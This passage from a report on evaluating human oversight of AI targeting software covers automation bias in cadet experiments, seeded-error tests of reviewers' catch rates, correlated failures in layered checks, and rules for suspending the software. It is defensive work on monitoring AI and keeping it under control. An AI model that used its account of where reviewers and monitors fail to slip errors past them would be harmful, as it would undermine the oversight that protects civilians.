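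The AI in these experiments was much weaker than today's, so AI probably now outperforms people on many tasks where people used to do better, except where officers have evidence that the software lacks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference, which is a problem for contracts that rely on explanations as a safeguard.

An acceptance test should run the same cases three ways: with officers alone, with software alone, and with both. The published DASH results cannot replace this test because they don't report what share of errors was caught. If the software alone avoids 45 of 50 errors and the combination avoids 40, the officers are making the results worse. The law may still require their judgement, so the remedy is to change what information they see and which decisions they make rather than remove them.

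### Tests on military cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These rates include trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences in skill, age, sex and views of AI.

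The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Telling officers how the software performed in trials, including where it failed, may therefore be worthwhile.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove West Point's training caused the difference. The surveys were three years apart, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the other group.

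Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as reluctance to trust algorithms. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include many people who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it counts 516 of them, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would have received AI advice only about 524 times in total.

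Rejecting good advice can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement and shot it down.

Testers can measure a catch rate only when they know the right answer, and some of an officer's decisions have no answer they can mark as right. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied such a decision with 62 US military cadets who had spent three months of a course working with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. The cadets then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, including 49% of those with the robot and 48%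 of those with the human. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Even so, the result matters for proportionality, the judgement that the law most clearly leaves to people. A cell can test how much the software sways its officers by giving two groups the same file with opposite recommendations. If one group calls the expected harm excessive and the other doesn't, the software is strongly influencing their judgement.

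Cadets have not approved real strikes, and comparable published experiments on serving officers are hard to find. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of mid-career officers and non-commissioned officers. A force would have to test its own people in any case, because the share of errors they catch depends on its screens, software and working hours.

### Seeded errors

Testers can calculate a catch rate only if they know which recommendations are wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows this at the time. In an exercise, they can place *seeded errors*, cases they know are wrong, among real ones. A seed based on the warehouse might list an ammunition store that satisfies every rule, with a recent image that shows no guards and washing on a line.

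People outside the cell should write the seeded cases. Two experienced officers should confirm beforehand that each case is wrong and that a careful reviewer could discover this in the time allowed. The reviewer must also give a valid reason for rejecting a case, since an officer who rejects the warehouse because of the weather has not found the error.

The number of seeds a test needs depends on the catch rate it has to establish. An officer with a catch rate of *c* has a *cⁿ* chance of catching *n* independent seeds in a row. At a catch rate of 90%, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a run of 29 without a miss supports a catch rate above 90% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, supporting a catch rate above 95% takes 59 in a row, and supporting one above 99% takes 299.

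An excellent officer who catches 98% of errors has only a 56% chance of passing this test by catching all 29. If the testers use 46 seeds and allow one miss, they can draw the same conclusion about the 90% level, and the officer's chance of passing rises to 77%. They have to fix the number of seeds beforehand, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the test.

The seeds also have to test the specific claim being made. If six officers split 30 seeds evenly and catch them all, the cell's average looks good, but five catches per officer support an individual catch rate only above 55%. Similarly, catching 29 wrong coordinates doesn't show that anyone would notice an outdated record.

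Some seeds should test whether people notice what the software leaves out. The cadet experiment measured only mistakes in which people followed wrong advice. It could not measure *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Officials' accounts of Minab include such errors. A tester could remove a safer target from the ranking, or switch off an alert about conflicting intelligence, and see whether anyone asks about the missing information.

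After each miss, testers can look for the cause by checking the three conditions for successful monitoring that Gaube and colleagues set out. If the evidence was not available, the screen or the database needs changing. If it was available but the officer did not notice it, the cause may be the layout or a lack of time. If the officer noticed it but misread it, more training may help.

Seeds must never reach a weapon, so the exercise should run on a network with no connection to one. The testers must also delete every seed afterwards, because any left in the target database would be a false entry.

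### Exercises and ordinary shifts

Officers may behave differently in an exercise, partly because errors are more common there. Suppose each file takes 20 minutes and one file in 20 is a seed. Reaching 29 seeds takes 580 files and 193 hours. If half the files are seeds, the test takes just over 19 hours, but the officers soon learn to expect something wrong in every other file. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A test packed with errors is therefore likely to overstate how well the officers catch them. The long test is better for deciding whether to accept a new system, and the cell can use short ones for practice.

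Tiredness has the same effect on the result. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start. If all the seeds arrive at nine in the morning, the result will not apply to the eleventh hour of a night shift. Testers should spread the seeds across the shift and report the last three hours separately. They should also keep phone calls, interruptions and pressure from planners who want an answer during the test.

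People who know they are taking a test usually try harder. Keeping the whole exercise secret would be difficult and perhaps unfair, but officers can agree to a programme of seeded errors without knowing the dates or the types of error. Testers can also compare review times in the logs. If officers spend 31 minutes on an ordinary file during the exercise but only a few seconds more than the 20-minute minimum on normal days, their exercise score does not describe their normal work. The testers should then repeat the test under conditions that produce normal review times.

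### When a second check adds little

A common response to a poor catch rate is to add another reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The general formula is

joint miss rate = share A misses × share of A's misses that B also misses

Suppose both officers read the same summary, and 30 of every 100 errors do not show up in it. Each officer misses those 30 and another 10 of the remaining 70. Even if the additional misses are independent, about 31 errors get past both officers, and a third officer would reduce this only to about 30. If both officers miss the same 40 errors, all 40 get past them.

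*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a similar distinction between reviewers who slip and reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a certain kind of failure. Further review can correct slips, but it cannot make up for a lack of understanding that all the reviewers share.

An automated check can have the same weakness as the system it checks. If the software that nominates targets and the software that checks them use the same image model, and that model mistakes school buses for troop carriers, the check will probably confirm the mistake. Buying the check from another company may not help, since both products could be built on the same model. The contract should require suppliers to name the model and data behind each check.

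The cell can measure whether the two layers are independent by giving both the same 50 seeds it already has and keeping each from learning what the other decided. If one layer misses 20, an independent layer with the same miss rate should miss about eight of those 20. If it misses 18, the joint miss rate is 36%, and the second layer adds very little because it catches only two of the seeds the first missed. The testers should then repeat the exercise with each layer aware of the other, because people may relax when they expect somebody else to check.

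Extra layers also block more sound recommendations. If two officers each independently reject 4% of sound recommendations, and either can stop a strike, together they reject 7.8%. In the example with 950 sound recommendations, two officers would reject about 74, compared with 38 for one officer.

### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers in this field have usually measured how well and how reliably the equipment works but not how it fits with its operators, even though that fit may affect its performance.

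The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, treats human–machine teaming and "calibrated trust" as critical areas to test. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies, which in practice means they have a high catch rate and a low false rejection rate. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that removing operators, or greatly reducing their involvement, calls for repeated evaluation as a system's capabilities grow.

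A contract still needs its own passing threshold. Test methods were far from settled in August 2025. That month, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society proposed an American standard for testing AI together with its users, and its working group was still developing an initial set of methods and measures (HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025)).

No acceptance test can cover every condition, and slides on the AI guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, state that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI systems. Testers will instead have to describe a system's abilities, limits and risks beyond the conditions they tested. Some failures will appear only in use, so somebody has to keep measuring the system's performance and have the power to stop it.

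### When to suspend the system

Measuring oversight protects people only if bad results lead to action. The table gives illustrative warning and suspension levels for the planning cell.

| Measure | Warning | Suspension | Who acts, and what stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed seeds, out of ten a month | Two | Three | The commander stops strikes on targets that the software nominated |
| Errors in 30 approved strikes, which an outside officer re-examines each month | One | Two | The commander stops strikes on that type of target |
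| Approvals in under 20 minutes without a recorded exception | None | One | The integration lead closes the approval tool until engineers find the fault |
| Rise in entries above the threshold since the last approved count | 10% | 25% | The integration lead restores the previous settings or version |
| Confirmed strike on a harmless building | None | One | The approving officer on duty stops similar strikes at once |

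The levels for seeds are a compromise between missing a decline and raising a false alarm. If the officers' true catch rate is 90%, they will miss three or more seeds out of ten in about 7% of months. If the rate has fallen to 60%, they will miss that many in 83% of months. Suspending at two misses would catch a decline sooner, but it would also stop a cell with a 90% catch rate in about one month in four.

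The table omits the override rate because it fluctuates too much in a cell this small. With 180 recommendations a month and a true rate of 6.8%, the number of rejections could vary from about six to 19 a month by chance. A sudden change is still a reason to look at the files, and a rate of zero for three months is a reason to run an unannounced exercise.

A systemic overseer who does not answer to the planners should keep the figures and be able to order the software suspended when a measure reaches its limit. If only the commander could act on the figures, a bad month in the middle of an offensive might not lead to a suspension. The commander may reverse a suspension order only in writing, with a copy to the next headquarters.

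People will suspend an AI system more readily if the suspension is narrow. In the hospital example of Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected diagnoses and reports the fault to the supplier. The cell could likewise stop the software from nominating warehouses but let it keep nominating radar sites. The cell would then need enough planners on duty who can rank the warehouses by hand. A ship under missile attack cannot switch off its defences, so its suspension level should trigger narrower bounds or a manual mode that the crew has practised.

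The cell should also rehearse the suspension. A tester announces a fault and times how long it takes for all the suspended software's nominations to disappear from every screen, including those at other headquarters. If the contract allows five minutes and an exported list is still in use an hour later, the authority to suspend the software is not effective in practice.

To restart the software, the commander should need a written explanation of the fault, evidence that someone has fixed it, and a new test with seeds of the type the officers missed. If the explanation is that the officers were tired, the new test should take place at the end of a night shift.
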